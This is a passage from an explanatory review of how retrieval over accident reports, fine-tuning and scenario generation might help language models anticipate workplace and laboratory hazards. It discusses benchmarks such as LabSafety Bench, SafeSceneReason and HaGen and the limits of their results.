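The system first cuts the records into passages. Half of the records have fewer than about 680 words, but the longest has more than 63,000, and searching it as a single item would lose most of its detail.

An embedding model then converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Its training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists, so "the tank burst" and "a vessel ruptured" should end up close together although they have no words in common. The system converts the planner's query in the same way and measures how close it is to each passage by cosine similarity:

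cos(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the query's embedding and d is the passage's. We get q · d by multiplying the numbers in matching positions in the two lists and adding the products. If we picture the lists as arrows, ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are the arrows' lengths. The similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If embeddings had only two numbers, a query of (1, 0) and a passage of (3, 4) would have a similarity of 3 ÷ (1 × 5), or 0.6.

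A work plan usually covers several activities, so one query is rarely enough. OpenAI's GPT-4o splits the plan into smaller queries where necessary and writes several rewordings of each, a step known as query expansion. If the Hawaii team had submitted its plan, one query might have been about filling a tank with hydrogen and oxygen, and another about feeding gas to a bioreactor. The system keeps a rewording only if its similarity to the original query is high enough, typically at least 0.8.

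This limit keeps the search on topic, but it could also exclude the most helpful rewordings. "A fuel and an oxidiser stored together in a closed vessel" describes the mechanism of the Hawaii tank accident, and searching for it might well find the silane cylinder that exploded in New Jersey. But it is further from the wording of the plan than "filling a cylinder with H2 and O2", so it is more likely to fall below the limit.

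For each rewording, the system collects the most similar passages, then pools them and drops any with a similarity below 0.5. It reranks the rest with a cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and a passage together and scores how well they match. This allows a closer comparison than embeddings do, because an embedding model compresses each text separately. A cross-encoder is also much slower, so engineers use it only on a shortlist. Reranking can move a good passage from fortieth place to first, but it cannot recover a passage that the earlier search missed.

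The system adds the best passages to GPT-4o's input. Other parts of the system list possible failure modes with their causes and effects, extract pairs of hazards and safeguards, and check which of these pairs the plan covers. If a past record had paired static electricity with grounding, the report on the Hawaii plan should have listed grounding as missing. The system then matches its recommendations to the laboratory's safety rules, and experts can correct the result.

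### The test on five work plans

No list existed of the relevant records for each plan, so the Oak Ridge team made one. It ran six versions of the search on five work plans and took the top ten records from each version. People then graded up to 25 different records per plan for relevance. The table shows precision and recall for the first five records that each version returned. The last column gives precision as a count out of 25, from five records for each of five plans.

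| Version of the search | Precision | Recall | Relevant records out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined (similarity, keywords written by a model, titles, reranking) | 0.92 | 0.243 | 23 |
| Title only | 0.88 | 0.234 | 22 |
| Keywords picked by statistical rules | 0.80 | 0.212 | 20 |
| Keywords only | 0.76 | 0.196 | 19 |
| Combined, with ten keywords | 0.72 | 0.184 | 18 |
| Similarity only | 0.68 | 0.177 | 17 |

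The combined search's recall of 0.243 is low mostly because each list held only five records. A precision of 0.92 means that 4.6 of the five were relevant on average, and 4.6 ÷ 0.243 is about 19, so the graders had found roughly 19 relevant records per plan. A list of five can include at most 26% of those 19, so the combined search came close to the highest recall possible.

A longer list would raise it. Ten records could reach 53%, and 19 could in principle reach 100%. But 19 records of median length come to about 13,000 words, which few planners will read before a routine job.

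The more serious problem is that the 19 include only the relevant records that at least one of the six versions found. If a plan hypothetically had 100 relevant records in the whole collection, the true recall of the combined search would be below 5%. The six versions also tend to miss similar records, because they all start from the words and subject of the plan. If none of them found a case like the New Jersey cylinder, as is likely, it would not count as missed. A later section covers other methods for estimating what a search has missed.

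The share of relevant records a search finds can also differ from the share of hazards it finds. Suppose that 18 of a plan's 19 relevant records describe falls and one describes an electrocution. A search that returned five falls would have the same precision (100%) and recall (26%) as one that returned four falls and the electrocution, but the planner would learn about the electrical hazard only from the second.

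With only five plans, the differences between versions are also uncertain. The best version, combined search, found six more relevant records than the worst, similarity search alone. The reported spread implies that similarity search found nothing relevant for one plan, while combined search found at least three relevant records for every plan, so that one plan accounts for at least half of the gap. Searching by title alone found only one fewer relevant record than combined search, probably because a work plan's title names the job and the graders were looking for records about similar jobs.

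The team also had GPT-4 grade 20 finished reports against their work plans, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average scores were 5 for accuracy, 4 each for clarity and usefulness, and 3 each for completeness and specificity. All five averages are whole numbers, so GPT-4 may have given nearly every report the same scores. Only the completeness score bears on foresight. It suggests that the reports left out hazards that GPT-4 could think of, but GPT-4 had no list of the hazards actually present. Neither test checked whether the system would have caught a hazard that later hurt somebody, or one that an experienced planner had missed.

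### When extra text makes answers worse

Finding the right record is only useful if the model then gives a better answer. The most detailed evidence on this comes from laboratory safety. In *LabSafety Bench* (2024; journal version January 2026), Zhou, Yang and colleagues tested 19 models and then tried to improve some of them with retrieval, tools and further training.

The benchmark has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with an image, and 404 written laboratory scenarios. In one scenario, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates. Each scenario has four hazard questions, which cover the most common hazards, what could go wrong through improper operation, harm to the laboratory environment, and the most likely accidents. That makes 1,616 hazard questions. Another 1,512 questions are about the consequence of a given decision, for a total of 3,128 open-ended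 tasks.

The hazard questions come closer to testing foresight than most published tests do, because the model reads about work in which nothing has gone wrong yet. But GPT-4o drafted the scenarios and answers starting from official safety guidance rather than accidents, and doctoral students and postdocs with at least three years of laboratory experience corrected them. The test therefore measures how well the model agrees with informed people about which hazards to expect in a scenario, and the answer key probably omits non-obvious ones.

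GPT-4o scored highest on the text-only multiple-choice questions, at 86.55%. Fifty people with safety training, mostly students, averaged 65.52% on a sample of the questions, but they had to answer from memory. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on predicting consequences, at 85.85%. The top score on identifying hazards was lower, at 67.85%, by GPT-4o-mini. The models averaged 70% on the most common hazards but only 53% on improper operation, which would include using a compressed-air tank for hydrogen.

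The hazard score is a form of recall. The model o3-mini marked whether each answer covered each item in the key. Zhou and colleagues reviewed more than 200 of these judgments by hand and found no errors. Wrong or trivial additions did not lower the score, so long answers had an advantage. When the researchers made every model name exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini overtook GPT-4o-mini. Going from three hazards to five raised scores more than going from five to ten.

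The retrieval trial used a standard design, in which a program found the two passages most similar to each question and added them to the model's input. The passages came from official guidance, such as documents from OSHA and the World Health Organization. Most models became noticeably less accurate, including some of the strongest. The passages should have helped at least with the multiple-choice questions, which the researchers had written from the same kind of guidance.

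Zhou and colleagues call the cause "contextual distraction". In their explanation, even a correct and relevant passage can distract the model from small details in the question that determine the answer. If someone asks about a particular tank with a particular gauge, retrieving a page of general advice on compressed gas makes a general answer more likely.

A separate trial in the same work supports this. GPT-4o wrote short safety notes on the topic of each question, such as fume hoods, without seeing the question itself. The researchers then gave the notes to other models. These are the results on text-only multiple choice when the models answered directly, without worked examples or written reasoning:

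| Model | Accuracy without notes (%) | With notes (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 46.5 | 62.5 | +16.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.2 | 71.8 | +6.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.3 | 75.8 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.4 | 78.8 | −1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.9 | 81.7 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.1 | 74.8 | −5.3 |

The notes helped the weak models, which lacked the knowledge, and slightly hurt the strong ones, which already had it. This suggests that general guidance is the wrong thing to retrieve for a capable model. An accident record is different because it may contain information the model lacks. It might also distract the model more, since an explosion is more vivid than a rule about fume hoods. The trial did not test accident records, so it does not show how well they would work.

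Zhou and colleagues also tested ChemCrow, an agent that gives a language model a set of chemistry tools, and found inconsistent gains. Fine-tuning did better, at least for small models, with improvements of about 5 to 10%. Llama 3 8B improved mainly on the type of question it had trained on, and sometimes did worse than before on the others. However, training on hazard questions also improved its answers about consequences. That may be a sign of real learning, but the training and test questions came from the same benchmark, so the model could also have learned what the benchmark's answer keys tend to contain.

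All of these models are old by now. The newest, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, came out in January 2025, and Vicuna dates from 2023. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that the journal received the manuscript in May 2025 and accepted it that November, so the models were already dated on publication. The 70% figure doesn't show what a leading model of late 2026 can do. The effect of retrieval on newer models is harder to guess, because they are better at ignoring irrelevant text but also know more, so general guidance has less to add.

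Newer tests have moved towards models that see and act. *LabShield* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for models that interpret images of a laboratory and plan work in it, where misreading a risk can lead directly to an accident. It tests perception and planning rather than retrieval, so the retrieval trial still needs to be repeated on current models.

### Same words, different mechanism

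Similarity search has a more basic weakness, which better models alone will not remove. It finds records that resemble the plan, but a plan mostly describes materials, equipment and tasks, and usually leaves out the mechanism of a future accident. The Hawaii plan would have mentioned hydrogen, oxygen, a tank and bacteria, but not static electricity, because nobody had thought of it.

A search with that plan would probably have returned hydrogen leaks, hydrogen fires and perhaps problems with bioreactors, with few results relevant to the silane cylinder. The search that Inoue and colleagues built for Japanese gas incidents had the same fault.

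*AISA* (Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich, 2026) describes an assistant for planning highway construction. Before a task, a safety professional normally does a job safety analysis, which involves breaking the task into steps, listing the hazards of each step and choosing safeguards. The assistant adds past accidents, pictures and guidance to that analysis. It runs on local computers, so contractors do not have to send sensitive reports to an outside company.

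The researchers started with a Pennsylvania Department of Transportation manual that covers 47 maintenance activities. They had earlier matched 965 accident narratives to 46 of these. They described each activity in a few sentences and used the description as a query to search the narratives. With the best of five embedding models, the first ten results contained an average of 23.1% of an activity's matched accidents, and the first hundred contained 61.5%.

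This is far better than chance. Ten narratives picked at random would contain about 1% of an activity's accidents, and a hundred would contain about 10%. But the search still left out more than a third of the accidents when it listed a hundred narratives, and the length of the list can't explain these misses as it did at Oak Ridge. An activity had 21 accidents on average, so a list of a hundred had room for all the accidents of nearly every activity.

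The scores behind these averages vary greatly between activities. The next table gives average precision, which is 1 when all the relevant records come before any others and close to 0 when they are scattered far down the list.

| Activity | Accidents | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Chipping brush with a wood chipper | 2 | 1.00 |
| Using a skid steer (a small loader) | 28 | 0.670 |
| Putting up or taking down scaffolding | 26 | 0.619 |
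| Patching pavement | 27 | 0.026 |
| Cutting road shoulders | 11 | 0.025 |
| Setting up mobile traffic control | 9 | 0.020 |
| Flushing pipes | 1 | 0.012 |

Retrieval worked well for activities with distinctive equipment, such as a wood chipper, because few other accidents involve it. It worked badly for ordinary pavement work because the accident reports all mention the same trucks, rollers and asphalt. For patching, it did no better than a random ordering of the 965 narratives, which would score about 0.03. The only pipe-flushing accident ranked roughly 83rd.

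Smetana and colleagues reasonably regard their figures as lower bounds, because each accident counted towards only one activity even when it could belong to several. In one accident in their records, a car drove through the cones and hit a worker who was grinding off road markings. The same thing could happen to a crew patching the road, so that crew should hear about it. But if the narrative was filed under another activity and a search for patching accidents returned it, the test would count that result as an error. Even a perfect score would only show that the search finds accidents from the same kind of work. Finding the same mechanism in different work is the problem of transfer, which has its own section.

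A fixed manual is also not enough, because the researchers found in their earlier work that a substantial share of real accidents happened during activities the manual does not cover, such as milling. New accidents therefore have to be added to the collection as they happen. The assistant includes small classifiers that code each incoming narrative by event, source, type of injury and body part, and estimate whether it has enough detail to be useful. The researchers trained these classifiers on the federal severe injury file, which has over 100,000 entries. On held-out entries, the classifiers identified the event correctly 75% of the time and the source of injury 69% of the time.

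The classifiers did worse on 100 narratives of fatal accidents from another OSHA database, where they agreed with labels by one of the researchers 57% of the time on average. They also predicted an amputation in 39 of the 100 cases, and all 39 were wrong. The severe injury file contains many amputations, so the classifiers had evidently learned to predict them often. The estimate of detail was also unreliable, because it measures how confident the classifiers are, and they were often confident about narratives unlike any they had trained on.

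### Ways to improve the search

The simplest remedy supported by evidence is to combine several kinds of search, as the Oak Ridge team did. Its combined version found six more relevant records than similarity search alone, but the version with ten keywords did worse than searching by title. The test also did not separate the effect of reranking from that of the keywords and titles.

A longer list of results also helps. In the highway test, recall rose from 23% with ten results to 62% with a hundred. People will not read a hundred accident reports before patching a road, but a language model could read them and group them by mechanism. Reading that many might also make it less accurate. In the laboratory trial, two passages of correct guidance made most of the models less accurate, and nobody in these studies tried giving a model a hundred accident reports.

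The choice of embedding model also matters, and the best one depends on the task. In the highway study, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large was the best of the five models at matching activities to accidents, with an average precision of 0.277, compared with 0.175 for a small open model, Qwen-Embedding-0.6b. Qwen was better at finding the passage that answered a question about safety documents, ranking the right passage first 45% of the time, compared with 33% for OpenAI's model.

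The Oak Ridge team chose its embedding model with a test of 100 questions it wrote about 15 incident records. A larger Qwen model scored highest, with 75.3% of answers correct, and text-embedding-3-large scored lowest, with 60.1%. Answering a question about a known accident is easier than finding accidents relevant to a plan, because the question already contains words from the record. If the highway results apply to energy laboratories, the team may have chosen the wrong model for finding accidents relevant to a plan.

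None of these changes directly addresses the gap between wording and mechanism. Smetana and colleagues expect reranking and combined searches to improve their results but tested neither, and both would still start from the description of the activity.

*Contextual Distraction* suggests having the model answer before it retrieves anything, then reconcile its answer with what it finds. The commentary reports no test of this idea. In hazard review, the model would read the plan before any retrieved text could distract it, and its first answer could supply better queries. A model that had written "fuel and oxidiser in one closed vessel, no grounding" about the Hawaii plan could search for those words, and the silane cylinder would then be a much closer match. But this search would cover only mechanisms the model had already thought of, and it could miss a record the model needed as a reminder.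 It would therefore make sense to search with the plan's own wording as well.

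## Training models on accident reports

A search needs a query, and a work plan rarely names the mechanism behind a future accident. Training might avoid this problem. A model trained on enough reports of static igniting gas might mention static when it reads the Hawaii plan, even if the plan's wording is nothing like that of the reports. So far there is good evidence that such training raises test scores, but much less evidence that it produces this kind of foresight.

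Accident reports can change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in three ways. One is pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of public text. The CSB and other agencies publish their reports online, so the leading models have probably trained on many of them. Outsiders cannot tell which ones, or how much a model retained. So when researchers test a model that they haven't trained on accident reports, it has still had an unknown amount of that training during pretraining.

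In continued training, developers take an already trained model and train it further on the text of the reports. *NASP-T* (2025) describes two aviation examples, SafeAeroBERT and Aviation-BERT, which were trained on more than 400,000 and more than 500,000 reports, respectively, from pilots and federal investigators. It says both did better than general-purpose models at sorting reports into at least some categories. This shows that they handled aviation's jargon and abbreviations better, but sorting finished reports doesn't test whether a model can anticipate hazards. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) warns that models trained further on raw documents often memorise them shallowly and cannot use what they memorised for reasoning.

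The remaining route is fine-tuning on questions or tasks made from the reports, and the choice of task matters a great deal. *Domain-Adapted Pre-trained Language Models for Implicit Information Extraction in Crash Narratives* (2025) fine-tuned open models to extract details from US road crash narratives, which is useful for statistics but involves no prediction. *SafeSceneReason* (August 2026) used questions about causes, hazards and safeguards, which is closer to the work of reviewing procedures. A later section covers an unsuccessful attempt to fine-tune models on aviation reports.

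### How SafeSceneReason made its questions

The researchers collected more than 80,000 public reports from the CSB, OSHA and a federal programme that investigates workplace deaths. They kept only reports with informative figures, such as photographs and diagrams, and made 13,114 questions from the CSB and workplace-death reports. (The project also has 110,581 questions about ordinary workplace photographs, but those do not come from accidents.)

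Software first extracts each figure with its caption and the surrounding text, discarding logos, duplicates and figures with too little context. The next step is to list the evidence and label each item by its source: visible in the figure, visible but in need of explanation from the text, or found only in the text. In a photograph of the Hawaii tank, for example, the gauge would be visible, but the shocks the researcher had felt would be known only from the text. The labels prevent questions that present information from the text as if it were visible in the figure.

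The pipeline then links the evidence in a graph and uses the links to build a reasoning path, such as a comparison of two figures or a step from a cause to a safeguard. The path sets the premises and the range of permissible answers before the pipeline writes the question. Most questions have four options, one of them correct, but if the pipeline cannot find convincing wrong options, the question requires a short answer. A final check tests whether the evidence supports the answer, the reasoning is coherent and the wrong options are in fact wrong. Questions that fail are repaired or discarded.

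The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters that accepts images as well as text. They trained one version on 8,810 questions with only the letter of the right answer, and another on 8,783 questions with written reasoning followed by the letter. Both used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The test had 1,000 questions, and the researchers removed every training question that shared a source document, image or wording with a test question.

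The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the three states of the small model and for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model without that fine-tuning.

| Type of question | Number | Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | Trained on answers only | Trained with written reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 279 | 24.7 | 70.6 | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| Space and structure | 164 | 45.7 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 86.6 |
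| Causes | 163 | 49.1 | 80.4 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Comparison | 108 | 25.0 | 71.3 | 92.6 | 80.6 |
| Combining evidence | 101 | 36.6 | 74.3 | 85.2 | 91.1 |
| Hazard identification | 84 | 48.8 | 77.4 | 82.1 | 89.3 |
| Compliance with rules | 74 | 35.1 | 82.4 | 96.0 | 93.2 |
| Choosing safeguards | 27 | 70.4 | 77.8 | 85.2 | 92.6 |
| All | 1,000 | 37.4 | 75.1 | 89.0 | 88.7 |

Impressively, a model small enough to run on one good workstation matched GPT-5.6 Sol overall and beat Gemini 3.1 Pro (80.3%) and Claude Fable 5 (74.1%). But its weakest category was hazard identification, the one most relevant to this topic. It got 69 of the 84 questions right, against 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap that could be due to chance. Training on written reasoning also helped least in this category. It produced 139 more correct answers than training on answers only, but 72 of those were about quantities or comparisons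 and only four were about identifying hazards.

### What the model may have learned instead

Each report is on only one side of the split, so the model could not simply have memorised the test answers during fine-tuning. It could still have learned patterns in how the pipeline writes questions, because the same pipeline wrote both sets. Wrong options written by software often share a trait, such as being vaguer or more extreme than the right one. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) notes that models can score well above chance on multiple-choice tests when they see only the options. Running SafeSceneReason's fine-tuned models on the options alone would be an easy way to measure this.

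The version trained only on answers gained 37.7 points, compared with 51.6 for the better version, which suggests that much of the gain is not knowledge of accidents. One choice among four carries at most two bits of information, so the answers to all 8,810 questions contain at most 17,620 bits, about as much as 2,200 characters of plain text. If training scored only the answers, as is usual, it could hardly have taught the model many accident mechanisms. More likely, the model got better at using abilities it already had, such as reading a chart and committing to one option.

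The untrained model had trouble with the multiple-choice format. It was right 52.4% of the time when the correct answer was option A, but only 31.6% to 33.6% of the time when it was B, C or D. Guessing A when unsure does not lower the expected score on this test, because each option is correct equally often. But choosing A when the model could have worked out that C was right does lower the score, and training that corrects this habit raises the score without teaching the model anything about accidents. Small models are especially prone to this. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the score of a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell by 56.9 points on one test when the correct answer moved from A to B, and that the problem was much smaller in larger models.

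The obvious control is missing. The researchers could have run the same pipeline on illustrated documents without accidents, such as equipment manuals, and trained the same model on an equal number of those questions with equally long reasoning. Then

gain from accident content = score after accident questions − score after control questions.

If, to invent a figure, the control model scored 80%, accident content would account for only 9 of the 51.6 points.

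*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) shows why such a control is useful. Before fine-tuning, one model in the study answered "true" to 74% of a set of true/false statements with the options in one order and 98.5% with them in the other. After fine-tuning on other types of question, it answered "true" to 92–100% in both orders. Training had changed its answers to statements outside the training set without improving them.

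Even with a successful control, the test would fall short of measuring foresight. Suppose a question showed the Hawaii tank and offered static discharge, overfilling, a corroded weld and a blocked relief valve as possible causes. Someone who had never thought of static might well pick it from that list, but the laboratory had no such list in November 2015. The questions also draw on finished reports, in which even the choice of figures reflects hindsight. A high score therefore shows that a model can interpret evidence about a past accident when the right answer is among the options.

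### More caution, but no more causes found

*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) fine-tuned the same base model on a more open-ended task. The 545 training cases came from transport accidents, chemical accidents investigated by the CSB, vehicle defects and server failures. The model sees a short brief and an index of the evidence, requests items over several turns, then either states a cause or leaves the case open. Many official investigations end without establishing a cause, so leaving a case open can be the right answer. A stronger model, GPT-6 Sol, was given the official findings and wrote the example investigations used for training.

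The researchers tested the model on 64 other cases, all from official reports. It named the right cause in 54% of them before training and 56% after, a difference of about one case. But the share of answers that presented a suggestion as an established fact fell from 97% to 35%, and the share that named the right cause without overstating it rose from 3% to 43%. GPT-6 Sol both wrote the training examples and judged these answers, but a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also found a large drop in overstatement, from 81% to 11%.

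Training on several hundred worked investigations made the model much more careful but not noticeably better at finding causes. Gemini 3.8 Flash, without this training, found the right cause in 84% of cases but overstated the evidence in 91%. The lack of improvement in finding causes is discouraging for hazard review, because a reviewer's main job is to find what others have missed. Further training might still help, since 545 cases is a small number and the examples mainly taught when to close a case. Even so, the result makes it seem less likely that SafeSceneReason's rise from 49% to 93% on causal questions reflects a new understanding of how accidents happen.

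### Facts in the weights and facts in the input

Even if training put the facts of an accident into a model's weights, the model would still have to apply them to a procedure that looked different. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models often fail to do this, and that they usually do better when the same facts are in the input.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented facts, so that the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. A typical training sentence was "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test question was whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The paper compared Gemini 1.5 Flash fine-tuned on the sentences with the same model given them in its input. On one set of facts, about fictional celebrities, the fine-tuned model got almost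 none of the reversed questions right, while the model with the facts in its input got almost all of them. The gap was smaller on other sets, and on the hardest questions, about categories with only one known fact, having the facts in the input barely helped.

Accident mechanisms are more like chains of facts than single facts. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on biomedical and academic facts that were new to them. For example, one fact was that a certain gene is expressed in the embryo, and another was that a certain drug targets this gene. The models recalled single facts 97% to 99.8% of the time. When a question required joining two facts, such as which drug targets the gene expressed in the embryo, they were right only 5% to 18% of the time. Similarly,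 a model could learn that a person can carry a charge to a gauge and that a tiny spark ignites hydrogen, but never connect the two facts.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the models had apparently stored the facts in the wrong layers for chaining them together. Dai and colleagues copied a model's internal representation of the first item in the chain from one layer to another. With the best choice of layers, this raised accuracy on the chains to between 18% and 54% without adding new information. A training method based on this finding nearly doubled accuracy for one of the models. Questions that asked what two items had in common were much easier, at 77% to 98%, perhaps because the model had already given the same answer in training.

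A related explanation is that training stores information in the form that the training task needed. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) contrast this with rats, which can explore a maze when they are not thirsty and later run straight to the water they passed. Models mostly fail to reuse what they learned in this way. A model trained on the question "What ignited the gas in Honolulu?" may not be able to use the answer when someone asks what could go wrong with a new tank. Putting the original episode back into the input helped in their experiments, but they used an ideal search that always supplied a relevant episode, which searches of real accident records are far from doing.

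The gap is smaller with whole documents. *Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B the same documents in several ways and averaged its scores over five sets of questions on subjects from patient records to IT support.

| Where the document was | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (question only) | 24.9 |
| In the input | 73.6 |
| In added weights (LoRA) | 64.5 |
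| In all the weights (full fine-tuning) | 59.8 |

LoRA did fairly well here, but each set of added weights held a single document, and the researchers always picked the right one. When they retrieved three documents and averaged their weights, the score on financial questions fell from 34.5 to 4.9. Training one set of weights on all the documents together scored 13.0, which was better but still poor. The questions were about what a document contains, so even the 64.5 score measures recall and reading more than the ability to use the information in a new situation.

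Supplying information in the input also has limits. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found that even the best models tested could not reliably use new patterns defined in the input. In *CL-bench* (2026), leading models often followed the explicit requirements of new material but failed when a task needed deeper reasoning. Retrieval also requires a person or the model to realise that a search is needed. *From Memorization to Absorption* points out that this often fails when partial knowledge is enough for a confident wrong answer, which fairly describes what happened at the Hawaii laboratory.

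The size of an accident corpus is another argument for training. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), a theoretical analysis, guarantees an advantage for fine-tuning over learning from the input only when the material is too long for the input, as an accident corpus usually is. But a good search reduces the corpus to a few reports that fit, so the argument is strongest for lessons spread thinly over thousands of short records.

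### Choosing between training and retrieval

Results from nuclear power exams seem to favour training. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested models on 697 multiple-choice questions from real US exams for reactor operators. An open model with 31 billion parameters scored 51.9% unaided and 62% to 65% when given passages from engineering handbooks. Fine-tuning it on 3,577 exam questions with written reasoning raised its score to 75.6%. Fine-tuning it and giving it the passages raised the score to 79.8%, just short of the 80% that a human candidate needs to pass.

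The comparison was uneven, however, because retrieval searched textbooks while fine-tuning used the regulator's question bank, from which examiners took 40 of the 50 questions in each exam paper. The researchers removed exact copies of test questions from the training set, but examiners had also reworded five bank questions per paper, and the originals could remain. The exam also tests engineering knowledge, not whether a candidate can spot a hazard in an unfamiliar procedure. The result is therefore better evidence that practising an exam helps with that exam than that fine-tuning teaches a model to spot hazards. Similarly, small models in LabSafety Bench improved mainly on the type of question they had trained on.

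Updating is easier with retrieval. When the CSB publishes a report, an operator can add it to the index the same day, whereas a fine-tuned model needs another round of training and testing. This advantage matters even more for corrections. For example, the Honolulu Fire Department blamed the gauge's electronics, and the UC Center for Laboratory Safety later disagreed. An operator can keep both accounts in the index with their dates, or remove one. Removing the first explanation from a model's weights is much harder, and it is difficult to confirm the removal.

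Planners will also want to know which accident a warning comes from. A retrieval system can show them the source passage. A fine-tuned model may name a report, but it generates that reference like the rest of its answer, so the reference can be wrong. SafeSceneReason keeps the source of every training question. Researchers can use these records to audit the questions, but the records don't show users which questions led to a particular answer.

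Training can also damage other skills, a problem known as forgetting. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that full fine-tuning severely weakened the model's general abilities. Large added modules of one type did too, lowering its score on school mathematics from about 92% to about 60%. That would be a serious loss in a reviewer that has to check pressures and quantities. LoRA caused no such damage in their tests. In the nuclear study, which also used LoRA, accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 71% to 65% on questions with images and rose from 47% to 78% on text questions. The drop is only eight questions and may be chance, but an average over all questions would have hidden it.

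Gaps in the training material can be just as hard to see. On one of the nuclear papers, from 2015, the untrained model scored 3.7 points below its average for that type of reactor, and the fine-tuned model scored 10.7 points below its own average. Hwang and colleagues infer that the training questions had covered the paper's topics poorly. Training on accident reports would tend to leave gaps in the coverage of rare mechanisms.

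The hardest failure to detect is when a model learns the style of accident reports but not the mechanisms they describe. Every report ends in an accident, and most give a cause in a confident official tone, so a model can learn to produce warnings that sound like an investigator's for any procedure. Bi and colleagues showed that a model readily copies the mix of outcomes in its training data. When they left out the examples in which the investigator leaves the case open, the fine-tuned model never left a case open, and it overstated the evidence in 84% of its answers. Similarly, a model trained only on procedures that ended badly may label every procedure dangerous.

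Adding procedures that went safely should help with this, although such records are scarce. Teaching the mechanisms may require a different kind of training text. In the experiments with invented facts, Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training documents in its input and write out what followed from them, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data often worked as well as putting the facts in the model's input, and sometimes better. For the Hawaii report, the added text might explain why the same spark would be dangerous with a tank of silane and nitrous oxide but not with a tank of plain air. None of these studies tried this with accident reports.

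## Finding hazards that no report describes

Retrieval and training both start from reported accidents, so neither is an obvious way to find a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone. Researchers have tried recombining factors from past reports into scenarios that nobody has reported. They have also tried to automate the methods safety engineers use to examine a process part by part, which do not require accident reports.

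### Recombining recorded factors

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* introduced HaGen (Hazards Generator), a system for inventing aviation hazard scenarios, in August 2026. It draws on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, whose coded fields include weather, light and phase of flight. An analyst names an outcome, such as a crew diverting to another airport, and can add conditions, such as clear skies. A language model then fills in 13 coded fields from fixed lists of values and writes an account of how these factors led to the outcome. The analyst also gets the most similar real reports and a plausibility score.

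The score comes from an older method, evolutionary abduction, which works backwards from an outcome to combinations of causes that might explain it. The method keeps a pool of candidate combinations, alters them repeatedly and retains the most plausible. For a scenario with p factors,

plausibility = sum, for k = 1 to p, of (k-factor combinations seen before with the same outcome ÷ all k-factor combinations in the scenario).

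A combination counts as "seen before" if at least one past report has it with the same outcome. Suppose a scenario combines icing with a failed flight computer and ends in an emergency landing. Past reports link each factor to an emergency landing, but no report has both factors. For k = 1, both factors have a precedent, which gives 2/2 = 1. For k = 2, the only pair has none, which gives 0/1 = 0. The scenario scores 1 out of a possible 2.

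The score does not depend on how often a combination occurred, which suits records that leave out uneventful days. But a copy of a past event always gets the maximum score, so the method also requires each scenario to differ from every past event. It measures the difference by Jaccard distance: the number of factors two events share is divided by the number that appear in either, and the result is subtracted from 1. The default minimum distance is just over 0.1. Two events with 13 factors each that differ in only one share 12 of 14 distinct factors, a distance of 0.14, so changing "night" to "dusk" could be enough for a scenario to count as new.

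The researchers drew 10,000 reports at random, dropped those with no recorded outcome, and held out 1,993 of the remaining 9,964 for testing. They tried three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-3.5. In each setting, they asked the model for 20 scenarios for each of ten kinds of outcome, 200 in total. The table shows the results for Llama, the best of the three. The last column gives the average Jaccard distance from a valid scenario to the nearest held-out report.

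| Setting for Llama 3.1 8B | Invalid outputs | Distance to nearest real report |
|---|---|---|
| No examples in the prompt | 4% | 0.80 |
| Three examples | 13% | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned, no examples | 97% | 0.44 |
| Fine-tuned, three examples | 12% | 0.58 |

An output was invalid if it broke the required format, used a value outside the lists or ended in the wrong outcome. The researchers chose to use three examples in the prompt without fine-tuning, which gave more invalid outputs but scenarios closer to real events. Fine-tuning on 1,000 real reports ruined the model's performance when the prompt had no examples, mostly because the model stopped producing the outcome the analyst had asked for. The distance of 0.44 in that row comes from only five valid scenarios. A leading model would probably make far fewer such errors.

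The researchers then compared HaGen with six methods that do not use a language model, three evolutionary and three based on causal graphs. All of them came closer to real reports than random selection did, and HaGen did not differ significantly from the other six. The language model therefore did not measurably improve the choice of factors. It did add the written account, which is useful because the same 13 factors can fit several different accidents. A second version, HaGen+, removes the invalid outputs by using evolutionary abduction to choose the factors and the language model only to write the account.

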